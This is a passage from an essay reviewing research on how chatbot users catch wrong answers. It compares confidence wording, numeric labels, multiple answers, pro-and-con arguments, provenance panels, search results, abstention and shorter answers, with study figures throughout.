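People who saw a wrong answer with either kind of hedge still did worse than people without any AI, who got 65% of the same questions right. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies a reason to avoid such wording.

How often people rely on an answer depends heavily on the exact phrase used to express confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 84% of the time after "I'm pretty confident it's" but only 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", although few writers would intend a difference. After "I'm not sure, maybe it's", the figure was 4%. Every percentage in the paper's list is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. But at 4% reliance, a correct answer helps readers little more than no answer would.

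Numbers aren't necessarily clearer. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. The first two readings would give very different figures for the ibuprofen answer, because most of it is right but the chance that all of it is right is zero. One user assumed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

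The researchers then tested several indicators of confidence and sources on 5,151 people, with questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The indicators slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The experiment measured perceptions such as trust, so it doesn't show whether the indicators helped anyone catch more errors.

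### Why doubt about a whole answer is hard to use

Even a well-calibrated warning about a whole answer does not show the reader which claim is false. If a chatbot introduced the ibuprofen answer with "I'm not sure about this", the student would have to spend 16 minutes checking all eight claims or throw away seven true ones. If the warning applied only to the 1969 date, the student could check that claim in two minutes.

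The problem is worse for longer answers, which often contain an error even when each claim is very likely to be true. An honest chatbot would have to describe many of them as probably wrong somewhere. Readers would then see the same phrase repeatedly, much like the general warning in Nahar and colleagues' first study, which helped only a little with minor fabrications.

### Comparing several answers

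If a model is guessing, it may guess differently when asked again. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested whether people benefit from seeing such differences. They asked 252 people in the United States and the United Kingdom which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave an answer, read one, two or three AI-written passages, and then answered again. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany, but they were otherwise very similar. Participants could not look anything up.

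The table covers people whose first answer differed from the one in the passages. Where three passages gave different answers, the AI's answer is the majority answer.

| Passages | Did not adopt a wrong AI answer | Did not adopt a right AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 of 3 | 1 of 12 |
| Two that agreed | 0 of 7 | 0 of 14 |
| Three that agreed | 1 of 9 | 1 of 12 |
| Three, split two to one | 5 of 16 | 11 of 38 |

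When all the passages made the same mistake, 18 of the 19 people who had started with the right answer gave it up. A dissenting passage made people less likely to accept the majority answer, by about the same amount whether that answer was right or wrong. The numbers are small, but there was no sign that disagreement helped people work out which answer was right. Some participants chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, so they were still relying on surface cues.

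Participants also answered questions about details in the passages. After adjusting for factors such as the share of correct passages, Lee and colleagues found that disagreement between passages improved scores on these questions for people who read two passages but had no significant effect for people who read three. Several participants said the conflict made them stop and read more carefully. The paper doesn't report how much time this took. At 240 words a minute, reading each extra passage of up to 180 words would take up to 45 seconds.

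Comparing several answers to the same question works best for errors that vary between answers. If a model picks a birthday at random, two attempts will agree once in 365 times. But if it gives the same wrong ibuprofen date in 90% of its answers, three independent attempts will all contain that date 73% of the time. The reader will then have taken extra time to check and become more confident in the error.

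Rewording the question may reveal more than repeating it. The AI tool in Spatharioti and colleagues' first experiment always returned the same response to the same query. Among people who made only one query, most of those who got a wrong response had pasted in the question as given, while those who got a right one tended to have rewritten it. All 11 people who made four or more queries, enough to look up each measurement separately, got accurate responses. People chose their own queries, so this evidence is only suggestive. Asking a different AI could also help, but in Yazan and colleagues' study doing so did not significantly predict accuracy when the chatbot was wrong.

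### Arguments for and against each option

An AI can set out the case for and against several answers instead of recommending one. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tried this with reports of illegal posts on social media in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give people a way to report such posts and explain in the report why they are illegal. Most users don't know the law well enough to choose between, for example, incitement and hate speech.

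In one study, 450 people in Germany saw a feed of 12 posts, two of which broke German law, and were asked to report the illegal ones under the right legal provision. A third had no AI help. Another third saw one provision suggested by the AI, already highlighted, with a short reason. The rest saw AI arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. For each participant with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

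| Measure | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point gain covers all the AI's errors, in which it favoured a provision that was close to the right one, related but too broad, or irrelevant. People with a single suggestion did worst when it was nearly right, and the arguments helped most in those cases. This is encouraging for partly true answers, where errors also tend to be close to the truth.

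When the AI was right, people given arguments were 4.7 points less accurate. The difference could be due to chance, but Sekwenz and colleagues could not rule out a real loss. If it is real, the arguments improve overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, they would lower accuracy by about three points and add half a minute to each report.

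The arguments may not explain the whole 28-point difference. The AI highlighted its choice for one group and selected nothing for the other, and people often accept a default. The 28 points also do not measure an improvement over working without AI, because the comparison was with an AI that made a recommendation.

Choosing the right provision didn't make people better at explaining it. Independent raters found no reliable difference in the quality of the three groups' written reasons. When the AI was right, arguments on both sides reduced accuracy more among Si and colleagues' participants than among people reporting a post. Si and colleagues' participants had to choose between conflicting facts, while people reporting a post could compare each argument with the post in front of them.

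### Evidence beside the claim

Links to sources lowered agreement with wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but readers still had to open a page and find the relevant sentence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that removes that step for claims about data. The chatbot analyses records of which pages visitors open on a shopping website. When a user points at a number in its answer, a panel shows how the chatbot calculated it, for example by selecting mobile users in South Africa and counting how many put something in their cart.

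In one experiment, 90 people rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong. In one of these, the chatbot had calculated the sources of website traffic for all ages but presented the result as applying to people aged 45 to 70.

| What people saw with each statement | Average rating of right statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
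| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Computer code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Panel with the steps, and errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without evidence, people rated the wrong statements as somewhat accurate. The researchers had already marked every error in red, in both the statement and the panel, so the panel's apparent success shows mainly that people believe accurate red marks. In ordinary use, another AI agent would have to find the errors first, and it might miss some.

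The code is a fairer test of evidence by itself, since it had no marks. It raised ratings of right statements and lowered ratings of wrong ones, even though about half of the people who saw it had little or no programming experience. But the people who saw the code were still undecided, on average, about the wrong statements, with a mean rating of 0.03. Law and colleagues measured ratings rather than decisions and did not report how long each group took.

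In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people in the United States each rated the accuracy of nine AI answers to general questions. Three answers were genuine, three slightly wrong and three very wrong. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results beside each answer, and a third had to run a web search for each answer. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

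| Search results | Genuine | Slightly wrong | Very wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Shown beside the answer | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Found by the participant | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results lowered people's ratings of wrong answers without lowering their ratings of genuine ones, which few other aids have done. The ratings gap between genuine and slightly wrong answers grew from 0.32 points to 0.62 when results appeared beside the answer, and to 0.74 when people searched for themselves. But people still rated the slightly wrong answers above the middle of the scale, even though about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer.

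The study doesn't report how much time the search results added. People who had to search also had to upload a screenshot as proof, which few users would do at home. Both groups with search results rated the AI itself about 0.2 points lower than the group without them did. A company that helps its users find errors may therefore make its product less popular.

### Changing what the model writes

The other approach is to have the model make fewer doubtful claims. It can abstain when it is unsure, give shorter answers, or mark which claims it looked up. A brief search found no measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how much less useful a chatbot is to people when it does any of these things, but existing figures give some idea of the trade-offs.

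In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, the newer model abstained far more often than the older one, and for every 100 questions it gave 49 fewer wrong answers and two fewer right ones. The models differ, so the drop in right answers can't be attributed to abstaining alone. A user who believed every answer would be much better off with the newer model, but one who looked everything up would save no time, because they would still have to look up the questions it didn't answer.

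When a model abstains on easier questions, users lose more right answers for each error they avoid. If each answer it withholds has a 90% chance of being right, they lose nine right answers, on average, for every error avoided.

A model can also ask for missing information instead of guessing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on questions that lacked information needed to answer them. The models asked for clarification in about a third of cases and guessed in the rest. Their guesses were less accurate than their answers to complete questions but expressed no more doubt. When a model asks, the user has to send one more message. For the woman in late pregnancy who wants something for her back, a single question could prevent the harm.

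Shorter answers leave fewer claims to check. Suppose an answer has 27 claims that are each 99% likely to be true and three that are each 70% likely. Leaving out the three doubtful claims lowers the chance of any error from 74% to 24%, but it also removes about two true claims on average. The doubtful claims are often rare facts that people can't easily find elsewhere. A student who wants to know when pharmacies began selling ibuprofen without a prescription gains little from an answer that leaves out the date. A shorter answer that omits a warning about stomach bleeding is more dangerous than a longer one that includes it.

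Marking the claims that a model looked up would show readers which ones it wrote from memory. If an answer had 30 claims and the model had looked up 20 of them, a reader could check the other ten in 20 minutes instead of spending an hour on all 30. But looking a claim up doesn't guarantee that the source supports it. At the rates found in the two audits of Google's AI Overviews, between two and nine of the 20 marked claims would lack support, and a reader who checked only the unmarked claims would miss them.
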